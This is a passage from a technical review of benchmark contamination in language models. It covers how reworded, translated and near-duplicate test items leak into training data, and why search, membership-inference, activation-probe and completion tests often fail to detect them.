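| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

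The Olmo developers had already filtered this data, so the remaining duplicates are probably skewed toward those that n-gram filters miss. These filters would presumably do better on raw text. Even so, the row for code embeddings shows that a search by meaning can fail as badly as a search by wording if the cut-off is too high.

The 76% and 100% also depend on the judge's accuracy, which Spiesberger and colleagues checked by labelling 190 pairs by hand. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. It did worse when the test item was a special case of the training problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates in any category.

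Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because of the misses and the small pretraining sample. This is less certain for CodeForces, because each problem had up to 500 candidates and one false alarm is enough to count it as duplicated. If the judges wrongly passed 1 pair in 500, about 63% of problems with 500 candidates and no duplicate would still appear to have one (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰). A sample of 190 pairs is too small to rule out an error rate that low, although the second judge should have reduced it. The MBPP result is more reliable because 90% of the items had a duplicate as their first match.

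### Gains on items that never leaked

Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half to see how such duplicates affect scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or artificial duplicates of one half, then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark. In another run, they trained it on the texts from its own corpus that were closest to the benchmark but were not duplicates. Runs without leaked items have a single score, which the table shows under unseen items.

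| Benchmark | Training texts | Seen items | Unseen items | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Duplicates with the most changes | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| | Similar texts | – | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
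| | Similar texts | – | 22.9% | not run |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| | Similar texts | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

On MuSR, training on duplicates of half the mysteries raised scores on the other half just as much. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning a gain that spreads to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Such gains undermine the usual way of reporting a clean score, which is to leave out the flagged items. If a search had flagged every leaked mystery, the developer would still have reported the score on the rest, 87.9%, as free of contamination, although the model scored 66.0% before the leak.

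The pattern is much less clear on the other two benchmarks. Paraphrases barely helped on ZebraLogic, and many of its "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data. Training on duplicates of MBPP raised scores on the related benchmark, HumanEval, by 11.7 points, more than it raised scores on MBPP, so that gain was not shallow. Even for MuSR, the evidence that nothing carried over to the related benchmark is weak, because Olmo 3 scores 28% there and guessing would give about 24%.

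The first experiments used only leaked material. For a more realistic test, the researchers mixed duplicates into 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, using four for each seen mystery, the rate they had estimated for MBPP items in Olmo 3's data. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on unseen mysteries than they did when trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the version trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. Four duplicates per item is a modest number, but 125 items had them, so one training example in twenty was a MuSR mystery.

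### Duplicates or ordinary practice?

One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its listed duplicate asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The same standard algorithm, which most programming courses teach, solves both. If a text that teaches a method counts as a leak of every item the method solves, then a textbook on long division contaminates every test of division, and we can no longer distinguish contamination from learning.

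This objection applies to most of the duplicates in Olmo 3's data. 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of MBPP pairs shared only an algorithm. Near-verbatim copies, paraphrases and translations, including translations into another programming language, made up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP sample.

Other researchers define a leak more narrowly. Xin's reviewers cleared any problem that had the same template as a test item but different numbers and a different answer, so they would have cleared the ferry with 60 passengers. Yang and colleagues found such a pair in GSM8K, an age puzzle about Emil in the test set and Diane in the training set, and left the field to decide whether it counts as a leak. A search result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge's definition. Some of the 52 "false" removals in Xin's sample might well count as leaks by Spiesberger's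 standard.

Spiesberger and colleagues answer the objection with their runs on similar texts, which should have raised scores if any practice on the same topic did, but did not. This proves little on MuSR, because the corpus held nothing like a MuSR mystery, and the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4. Newly generated mysteries that duplicate no test item would have been a better control. The equal gains on seen and unseen mysteries suggest that these might have raised scores as much as the duplicates did, in which case the model had learned how to do MuSR mysteries in general. On MBPP the texts were similar, and the model scored 48.8% after training on them, compared with 53.6% on unseen items after training on duplicates. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference could be chance.

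The researchers also acknowledge a more basic objection, that developers may reasonably want to include every common task in the training data. They reply that developers who do this should say so, because a benchmark score then no longer measures how well a model handles new kinds of problems.

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) ran the missing control in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, using the much older GPT-2 Large. They continued its pretraining on test items in various altered forms, then fine-tuned it on the ordinary training set. For comparison, they repeated each run with other items of the same kind, altered in the same way. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and on the Children's Book Test. Without extra pretraining, the model scored 41.8% on SQuAD and 19.4% on the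 Children's Book Test.

| Form of the extra data | SQuAD: test items | SQuAD: other items | Book test: test items | Book test: other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 53.4 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Answers by GPT-3.5 instead of the official ones | 52.7 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 49.0 |
| Extra text added to the passage | 53.6 | 52.9 | 49.1 | 50.5 |
| Answer options added (SQuAD) or wrong ones removed (book test) | 48.1 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
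| Passage removed | 38.8 | 44.6 | 46.5 | 40.8 |

Most of the improvement came from practice on the same kind of question. Leaking unaltered test items added another 8 points on the book test but only 1 on SQuAD, about as much as scores vary between runs. The effect of leaking altered items ranged from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 6. On SQuAD, leaked items in a format unlike the test's produced lower scores than ordinary practice. None of the alterations reworded the questions, and larger models memorise more, so the experiment does not show how much a reworded question would help a current model. It does show that a rise in score after a leak is not all due to the leak.

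### Translated leaks

A translation of the ferry item reveals as much as the original but shares almost no wording with it beyond the numbers. Whether an embedding search can find it depends on the embedding model. In the MMLU test by Yang and colleagues, an English model scored an F1 of 0.18 or less on Chinese translations in all three subjects. A multilingual model scored at least 0.94, but at the same cut-off it missed nearly all the English rewordings of US history questions. The judge scored at least 0.95 on the translations. Translations into another human language made up only 1.6% of the CodeForces duplicates and 1.0% of the MBPP duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues classified, so they may be rare in practice, at least in Olmo 3's data.

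Training on translated test items can still raise a model's score on the English originals. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained two models on translated test sets, with a separate run for each of seven languages and three benchmarks, and then tested them in English. On MMLU, the score of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters rose from 63.8% to between 65.3% (German) and 80.6% (Spanish), compared with 98.0% after training on the English test set. On MathQA, a set of maths questions whose answers are mostly numbers, its score rose from 42.0% to between 81.7% and 95.1%, probably partly because numbers stay the same in translation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, some translations lowered the score, which Yao and colleagues attribute to poor translation. Each run made 36 passes through the test set, which is again far more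 exposure than an accidental leak would give.

Three detectors that look for memorised English text were of almost no use on the 42 models with translated leaks. One of them, a statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate, flagged one model, fewer than the roughly two expected by chance.

Yao and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't depend on wording. They replaced the wrong options of each question with correct answers to other questions. The new options are usually irrelevant, which makes the question easier for a model that understands it, but they confuse a model that has memorised all of them as correct. The clean Llama 3 gained 26 points on the altered MMLU, while the model with the Spanish leak lost 18. In 41 of the 42 cases, the contaminated model gained less than the clean one. But an auditor rarely has a clean copy of the same model to compare against, and a model that already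 scores 95%, as some did on MathQA, can gain at most 5 points whether or not it is contaminated.

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small models on English training data plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the MMLU test set in Arabic. All four models' English scores rose with each increase in the Arabic share, by 2.8 to 11.3 points in total. A probability test detected the contamination no better than guessing, and a completion test gave a strong signal only for Llama. Results were mixed on XQuAD, where the model finds the answer in a given passage, and one model's score fell by more than half at 100% contamination.

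The MMLU gains may not all come from the leak. The runs with more Arabic also had more training in total, and no run added other Arabic questions for comparison. One model, Gemma, started at 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

As a diagnostic, Abbas and colleagues measured how often a model chose the same answer in English, Arabic and French. For Gemma, this rose from 27% to 85% at the full dose. Its English accuracy at that dose was only 28.4%, so most of the matching answers must have been wrong. Mistral's score rose most, but its agreement increased only from 24% to 31%, which an auditor could easily miss. High agreement doesn't prove a leak either, because a capable model that had never seen the benchmark would also give matching answers whenever it was correct in all three languages.

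## What do tests based on a model's probabilities miss?

An auditor who can't search the training data can use a probability test, which checks whether the model assigns an unusually high probability to an item's text. Such a test misses most reworded leaks, because training mainly raises the probabilities of the exact words in the training text. It also misses many verbatim leaks, because training on an item once in a huge corpus hardly changes those probabilities.

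### Perplexity and the least likely tokens

Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)),

where T is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between 10 equally likely tokens. A low value is a sign of a possible leak. Many papers use the loss instead, which is the logarithm of perplexity and ranks texts in the same order.

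Min-K% Prob ignores most of the text and averages only the least likely tokens:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E,

where E contains the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and |E| is their number. The assumption is that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model and a memorised text doesn't. Log-probabilities are never above 0, and values closer to 0 mean a more likely token.

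The table applies this to the first ten words of the ferry item, counting each word as one token. The log-probabilities are invented.

| Token | No leak | Verbatim leak | Reworded leak (the bus version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| ferry | −5.0 | −1.8 | −4.6 |
| leaves | −2.4 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| the | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| harbour | −2.1 | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| with | −1.9 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
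| 48 | −6.0 | −2.0 | −5.8 |
| passengers | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| At | −2.6 | −1.0 | −2.6 |
| the | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| **Min-K%, k = 20%** | **−5.5** | **−1.9** | **−5.2** |
| **Perplexity** | **11.0** | **2.4** | **9.9** |

With k = 20%, the score is the average for "ferry" and "48". An auditor who flags every item that scores above −3 catches the verbatim leak and misses the reworded one.

In this example, training on the ferry item raises the probability of "48" after "A ferry leaves the harbour with" from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 7. Training on the bus version teaches the model to continue "A bus sets off carrying" with "forty-eight", which does little to raise the probability of the ferry text.

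Min-K% can also miss a partial leak because it scores only the least likely tokens. If only the first 12 words of the ferry item leaked, most of the item's least likely tokens would come from the 16 words that didn't leak, so the score would hardly change. Perplexity would fall somewhat because it averages over all the tokens.

*Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues, 2024) found that rewording the items cut the best detector's catch rate from 21% to under 2%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

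Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the reverse case, scoring altered copies of texts the model had seen in their original form. They replaced 5% of the tokens with similar ones and set the threshold so that 10% of unseen texts raised a false alarm. The loss then flagged only about 2.5% of the altered copies, a lower rate than for texts the model had never seen. Part of the effect probably comes from the replacements, which are often less natural than the original words, so the result exaggerates how badly the loss test would do on an ordinary benchmark item that had leaked in altered form. Shilov and colleagues, who put the altered copies in the training data instead, found that near-copies still left a measurable trace.

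### Correcting for texts that are easy to predict

Some texts are easy for any model to predict, whether or not it has seen them. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the many false alarms from plain loss to this. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), Fu, Uzuner and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and found eight assumptions behind the detectors in them, including that a single threshold separates seen from unseen texts. They tested three. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, video subtitles it had trained on had an average perplexity of 13.2, while scientific papers it had not trained on averaged 8.0. Classing texts with a perplexity below 10 as seen would miss many of the subtitles and wrongly flag many of the papers. From their tests and earlier work, Fu and colleagues conclude that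 six of the eight assumptions can fail.

Several scores try to correct for this:

- Min-K%++ compares each token's log-probability with what the model expected at that position. It computes (log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − μₜ) / σₜ, where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the model's own predictions for the next token. It then averages the lowest k% of these values. A number such as "48" no longer counts as surprising just because many other numbers could have stood there.
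- A comparison with a reference model subtracts a second model's loss on the text from the loss of the model under test. An easy text has a low loss under both, so the difference is small.
- A comparison with altered neighbours creates slightly changed versions of the text and subtracts their average loss. A memorised text should be much more likely than its neighbours.
- The zlib score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with a standard program, as an estimate of how much information the text contains.

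These corrections can cause new misses. If the reference model's training data also contained the ferry item, both losses fall and the difference may disappear. Duan and colleagues point out that a good reference model needs similar but separate training data, which is hard to find when most developers collect the same web pages. Most of the reference models they tried worked poorly, and combining them all didn't help.

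Tests that compare an item with its neighbours have a similar weakness. If the version of the ferry item with three changed words leaked, a test that swaps words may create a neighbour close to the leaked text, and the original would then be little more likely than that neighbour. Fu and colleagues note that the comparison can also raise a false alarm when the original is more likely only because the replacement words are rare.

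### Exact copies that leave almost no trace

Membership inference is the general problem of telling whether a text was in a model's training data. Duan and colleagues tested five membership inference scores on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. These models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, papers, code and other text, and saw most of it about once. The seen texts came from the Pile's training set and the unseen ones from its test set. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model. In the last column, the unseen texts are instead Wikipedia articles written after the training data was collected.

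| Score | Whole Pile | Wikipedia, same period | Wikipedia, later articles as unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51.3% | 51.6% | 68.0% |
| Min-K% | 52.1% | 51.7% | 71.9% |
| zlib | 51.5% | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Altered neighbours | 51.1% | 52.0% | 62.6% |
| Reference model | 55.8% | 57.9% | 79.6% |

On matched texts, all five scores were close to guessing. The only source on which any of them passed 60% was GitHub code.

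Duan and colleagues give two explanations. First, the models trained on a huge amount of text, and on each part of it about once. In a separate set of models that had made several passes over their data, the AUROC rose roughly in line with the number of passes. Second, texts classed as unseen often overlap with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the 7-grams in the unseen Wikipedia texts also occurred in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in the unseen code. When the researchers kept only unseen texts with an overlap of at most 20%, the AUROC of the loss on biomedical papers rose from 50.6% to 78.0%. They warn that this selection also picks out texts unlike the training data, which are easier to recognise for that reason alone.

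The result is the same for benchmark items as for these ordinary documents. Braun cites measurements by Liu and colleagues on a model whose pretraining data deliberately included questions from two benchmarks. One benchmark's questions appeared once and the other's twice. Six probability scores had AUROCs between 46.1% and 53.0%, so they detected verbatim leaks of this size at about chance level.

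A newer experiment, *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), avoids most doubts about how the texts were chosen. It used copies of the Pythia models saved partway through training. The developers had shuffled the training data, so the text a model had already seen and the text still to come should differ only by chance. Classifiers that read the text without using the model could not tell the two groups apart. None of six probability scores, including Min-K%++, did significantly better than chance (an AUROC of 50%) on any of five models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The highest AUROC was 51.3%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true value could still be as high as 54%. An advantage that small is no use for judging one item, though a test that pools many items might be able to use it.

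None of these experiments rules out a stronger signal for test items that many websites have copied, or in much larger models. Scores in Duan and colleagues' tests tended to improve slightly with model size.

### Test sets that make detectors look better

Earlier papers reported AUROCs of 80% or more for several of these scores. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, explain why those figures are unreliable. They built "blind" classifiers that judged the data in eight published test sets without querying a model. On all eight, the blind classifiers did better than the best published result.

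WikiMIA, the best-known of the eight, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as seen texts and pages from after the start of 2023 as unseen ones. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best published detector, Min-K%++, caught 43.2% of the seen texts. A rule that only checked whether the latest date mentioned in a text was before 2023 caught 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts caught 94.7%.

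Even texts written a month apart can differ in ways that hint at their dates. In one test set comparing scientific papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a term linked to a conference deadline.

If a blind classifier succeeds on a test set, a detector's score on that set cannot show whether the detector learned anything from the model. The last two columns of Duan and colleagues' table come closer to showing how much of a score comes from the choice of texts. Replacing the unseen Wikipedia articles with later ones raised the reference-model score's AUROC from 57.9% to 79.6%, although the model had memorised nothing more. An auditor who compares an old benchmark with newly written questions could wrongly infer a leak, because the older questions may score as more familiar even without one.

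*Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a newer detector and compares it with a blind classifier. On four of six sources in the Pile, the blind classifier was at chance and the new detector's AUROC was between 50% and 57%. On code from GitHub, the detector reached 85%, but the blind classifier reached 79%. At a strict threshold, the detector still caught more than half of the code seen in training and the blind classifier caught none, so some of the detector's signal on code may come from the model.

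### Stronger tests and fine-tuned models

The near-chance results could reflect poor scores rather than a lack of memory in the models. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known tests, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). It works in three steps:

1. Train many reference models of the same design as the model under test, each on a random half of a large pool of texts. About half of the models will then have seen any given text.
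2. For each text, collect the losses of the reference models that saw it and of those that did not.
3. Check which of the two groups the tested model's loss fits better.

Suppose the reference models that saw the ferry item have an average loss of 2.2 on it, and those that didn't average 2.4. A tested model with a loss of 2.2 probably saw the item too. Because all these losses are measured on the same item, the comparison accounts for how easy or hard the ferry text is to predict.

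Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. With 128 reference models, LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUROC was only 54.7% to 69.9% for models trained for one pass over a normal amount of data. The AUROC did not rise or fall steadily with model size. For a model with 44 million parameters, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUROC from 62.0% to 74.4%.

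Scores that take less compute than LiRA miss a real signal, but even LiRA, which takes far too much compute for an outside auditor of a frontier model to run, finds only a moderate one. LiRA's success on a text was also unrelated to whether the model could reproduce the text, which suggests that LiRA and reproduction tests pick up different traces.

The evidence is mixed on whether these tests work better on fine-tuning data, which would be expected to leave a clearer signal because it is usually smaller than pretraining data and developers often train on it several times. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs between 55% and 59% for standard scores such as the loss and Min-K%, on texts that a blind classifier could not separate. Fu and colleagues found results ranging from chance to near-perfect detection. On one set of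 medical texts, perplexity had an AUROC of 62.5% when computed from the first 50 tokens of each example and 99.4% when computed from the first 200.

They say this difference arises because the first tokens are usually the prompt, and fine-tuning trains the model only on the response. If a developer fine-tuned a model on the ferry question with "43" as the response, the training would directly raise only the probability of "43". The question would appear word for word in the training data, but its perplexity might barely change.

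Testing the probability of the answer instead doesn't help, because a model that can do the arithmetic will also assign a high probability to "43". Braun makes the same point about detectors that read a model's internal state. If they read it after the answer, they may be measuring whether the model can solve the problem.

### Reading the model's internal activations

A model processes text in layers, and the numbers it computes in each layer, called activations, might contain traces of a leak that do not show in the final probabilities. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) claims to detect reworded leaks from such traces.

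LogitTrace works on problems with numerical answers. At the point where the answer begins, it converts each layer's activations into probabilities for the digits 0 to 9. It records how concentrated these probabilities are and how they change from layer to layer. A small neural network then classifies the problem as contaminated or clean. The method is based on the idea that a model settles on a memorised answer in its early layers but reaches a calculated answer more gradually. For the ferry item, a high probability for "4" in an early layer would suggest a leak.

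The table compares LogitTrace with perplexity on Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Wording of the tested problem | Perplexity: caught | Perplexity: false alarms | LogitTrace: caught | LogitTrace: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 1.1% | 95.6% | 5.6% |
| Rephrased | 29.2% | 0.4% | 63.1% | 2.2% |
| Small edits | 19.0% | 0.0% | 60.1% | 1.5% |
| Translated into French | 10.8% | 0.7% | 20.0% | 1.5% |

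On three other models, LogitTrace caught between 56% and 93% of the rephrased problems and between 46% and 78% of the translations.

However, these figures do not show that it finds reworded leaks. He and colleagues labelled a problem as contaminated if the model could complete its original text exactly, then reworded it for the test. In the ferry example, the model had memorised the ferry version and the researchers tested it on the bus version. With a reworded leak, the model has trained on the bus version and the auditor has the ferry version. Choosing problems that the model could recite also excluded any it had only partly memorised, which probably explains why perplexity did so much better on the originals here than in the Pile experiments.

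Another weakness is that the clean problems came from different benchmarks, all published after the models. LogitTrace may therefore have learned to tell old problems from new ones, or easy ones from hard ones. None of the four detectors that He and colleagues compared it with was a blind classifier, which uses only the text of the problems and not the model's outputs.

In a further experiment, a model was fine-tuned on a set of problems for 32 passes, and LogitTrace was applied to the same problems before and after. The share of problems it flagged rose from 2.2% to as much as 45.1%. Differences between benchmarks cannot explain this rise, because the problems were the same. After fine-tuning, the model could complete 78.5% of the problems exactly, so LogitTrace missed many that the model had memorised. The experiment did not test unseen problems of the same kind, so some of the increase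 may come from practice with that kind of problem rather than from memorisation.

LogitTrace also flagged 94.9% of the mathematics questions in MMLU, and the model's accuracy was 33 points higher on these than on the rest. This is consistent with earlier reports of contamination, according to He and colleagues. But a model might also reach its answers early on questions that are easy for it, which would produce the same gap without a leak.

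Braun's *Excess Separability*, from August 2026, tries to remove such alternative explanations. The method compares suspected items with reference items that the model should not have seen:

1. Record the activations in every layer as the model reads each item, before it reaches the answer.
2. For each layer, train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the suspected items from the reference items.
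3. Measure how the probe's accuracy changes from the first layer to the deeper ones. Differences in wording are already visible at the start, so the question is whether the model adds anything.
4. Repeat the comparison with two groups of reference items that differ in wording. The model has seen neither group, so any change with depth comes from the text, and the method subtracts it.
5. Shuffle the labels many times to find out how large a difference chance alone could produce.

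Braun applied this to a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. They had put randomly selected PIQA test items into its pretraining data, with 7 copies of each item in one version and 50 in another. The remaining items from the same file served as the reference. A blind classifier was right only about 51% of the time, so the two groups had almost no differences in wording that could mislead the probe.

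Braun tested each version of the model on the full items and on the questions alone, which made four comparisons. The comparison with 7 copies and the full items gave a p-value of 0.0075, which would normally count as strong evidence of contamination. But the same comparison with 50 copies gave 0.21, although more copies should leave a clearer trace. The cause was the correction in step 4, which depends on how the method splits the reference items. Its random variation was at least 1.3 times as large as the variation from shuffling the labels. When Braun accounted for this, the first p-value rose to 0.0745, and none of the four comparisons showed contamination.

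This negative result is weak evidence that the activations contain no trace of the leak. It covers only one benchmark and one small model, and the probe can detect only patterns that a weighted sum of the activations reveals. In simulations, the method reached 80% power only when the probe's accuracy rose by about one to two percentage points between the first layer and its peak, so it could easily miss a smaller effect.

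## What do tests that ask the model to repeat an item miss?

The three kinds of detector that need only a model's output text all depend on the model reproducing something it has memorised, so they miss leaks that it learned from but can't recite. A completion test asks the model to finish an item. TS-Guessing hides a wrong answer option and checks whether the model can restore it. CDD asks the same question many times and measures how alike the outputs are. All three can also raise false alarms when the missing text is easy to guess.

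### Completing an item from its first part

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven datasets, taking the training and test splits separately:

1. Pick ten random items from a split.
2. Give the model the first part of each item, its label if it has one, and the name of the dataset and split. Ask it to finish the item exactly as it appears there.
3. Have GPT-4 compare each completion with the original.
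4. Flag the whole split if there is at least one exact match or at least two near-exact ones.

The verdicts agreed with those of two human experts in 27 of 28 cases. But the experts applied the same rule to the model's completions and had no access to the training data, so their agreement shows that GPT-4 can recognise a match but not how many leaks produced no match. A sample of ten is also small enough to miss a partial leak. If a tenth of a benchmark had leaked and the model could recite every leaked item, ten random items would include none of them 35% of the time.

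Naming the dataset in the prompt can help a model recall an item, but it can also help the model guess one it hasn't seen. WNLI, a benchmark about what pronouns refer to, pairs a short text with a sentence that typically repeats part of it with the pronoun replaced. In one item, a dog has chased a cat up a tree and the text continues "It waited at the top." GPT-4 correctly supplied the paired sentence, "The cat waited at the top", when the prompt named WNLI, and wrote something longer when the prompt didn't. Golchin and Surdeanu treat such differences as a sign of contamination, but a model that knows WNLI's format could build the sentence without having seen the item.

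A model may also refuse to repeat an item. Golchin and Surdeanu tried an older method that prompts ChatGPT for the first items of a dataset. With GPT-4, the method gave no clear result for any split. They think the likely cause was filters that stop the model from reproducing copyrighted text.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models had seen MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. To test this, they gave models only the beginning of each problem, without instructions. The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out before the 2025 AIME contest and the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench.

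| Benchmark | Qwen: 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown | Llama 3.1 8B: 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

The MATH-500 result is hard to explain without a leak, because a model that was just good at predicting maths problems should also have completed some of the newer problems when given 60% of their text.

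Wu and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the correct answer to an incomplete problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when it saw 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. This exaggerates the difference, because Llama correctly answered only 1.6% of the complete problems in the same setup. Its instruction-tuned version is a fairer control, since it correctly answered 43.6% of the complete problems, and it still answered only 15.0% of the incomplete ones.

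They suspected a leak because reinforcement learning improved Qwen's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. When they repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. They conclude that the random rewards had brought out memorised answers. However, the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in form, since they are long calculations without any text and their answers often have many decimals.

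Small changes to the procedure can hide much of this memory. When Wu and colleagues put the incomplete problems in Qwen's chat format, correct answers fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. Further training has a similar effect. Given 60% of the text, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of MATH-500 problems, but the version Alibaba trained further as an assistant completed only 7.4%. Auditors of commercial models can usually test only the assistant version, through a chat interface.

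### Endings that a model can guess

Cutting the ferry item at 80% of its length, after 22 words, leaves the model to write "How many passengers are now aboard?" A model that has never seen the item could easily write that, because there is little else to ask. Cutting it at 60%, after 17 words, leaves the model to write "off and 11 get on. How many passengers are now aboard?" This includes the number 11, which the first part doesn't indicate.

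Whether the number matters depends on the scoring. Exact match requires every word to match. The more lenient ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. When the texts are equally long, the score is the sequence's length divided by the length of one text. A common rule flags scores of 0.75 or higher.

| Completion after 17 words | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Possible cause |
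|---|---|---|---|
| "off and 11 get on. How many passengers are now aboard?" | Yes | 1.00 | Verbatim leak |
| "off and 11 climb on. How many passengers are now aboard?" | No | 0.91 | Leak with three words changed |
| "off and 15 get on. How many passengers are now aboard?" | No | 0.91 | A guess |

Exact match misses the leak because three words were changed. ROUGE-L catches it, but gives the guess the same score. Neither would detect that a model had memorised the bus version, since that would not lead the model to continue the ferry text word for word.

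In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often completion tests go wrong. He ran seven open models with up to about 7 billion parameters on MATH-500. As a control, he used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models.

Exact match raised no false alarms when 40% or 60% of a control problem was shown. With 80% shown, it flagged 8.6% of the control problems, averaged over the models, and 6.2% of those from 2026. The ROUGE-L rule flagged 2.1% of the control problems with 60% shown and 13.1% with 80% shown. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be the only part left to complete when 80% is shown.

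On MATH-500, the share of problems flagged by ROUGE-L fell steeply as more words remained. The table gives the results for three of the models when they were shown 60% of each problem.

| Words left | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| 9–14 | 162 | 22.8% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| 15–24 | 105 | 16.2% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
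| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |

This pattern alone doesn't prove the flags on short endings are false, because a short ending is also easier to recite from memory. The control problems are better evidence. Anand had expected stock phrases such as "Express your answer as a common fraction" to explain at least 30% of the MATH-500 flags, but they explained only 21%. He thinks that in most of the other cases the first part of the problem determined the ending, as it does in the ferry item.

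He recommends showing the model at most 60% of an item's text and testing only items with at least 15 words left to complete. Showing 60% of the ferry item leaves 11 words, so it would qualify only with a shorter opening, which makes recitation harder even for a model that has memorised the item. An auditor who follows this advice will raise fewer false alarms but leave many short items unchecked.

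Anand also recommends comparing models from different developers. He kept a flag only if the models from other families typically scored below 0.5 on the same problem. This reduced the flags on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4% of MATH-500, and those on Olmo 3 from 8.0% to 1.6%. About half the Qwen flags survived, which supports the earlier finding of a leak. The absence of false alarms for exact match at 60% supports it too. But the comparison has the same weakness as a reference model in a probability test. If all the developers had trained on the same leaked item, all their models might recite it, and the rule would discard the flag.

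### Exact completions of deleted texts

Even a long, exact completion doesn't prove that the text was in the training data word for word. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* tested this. The researchers trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could produce from the first. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models on what was left. The new models could still complete about 40% of the passages. When a stricter filter also removed partial matches, models trained on the remaining data could complete about 1%.

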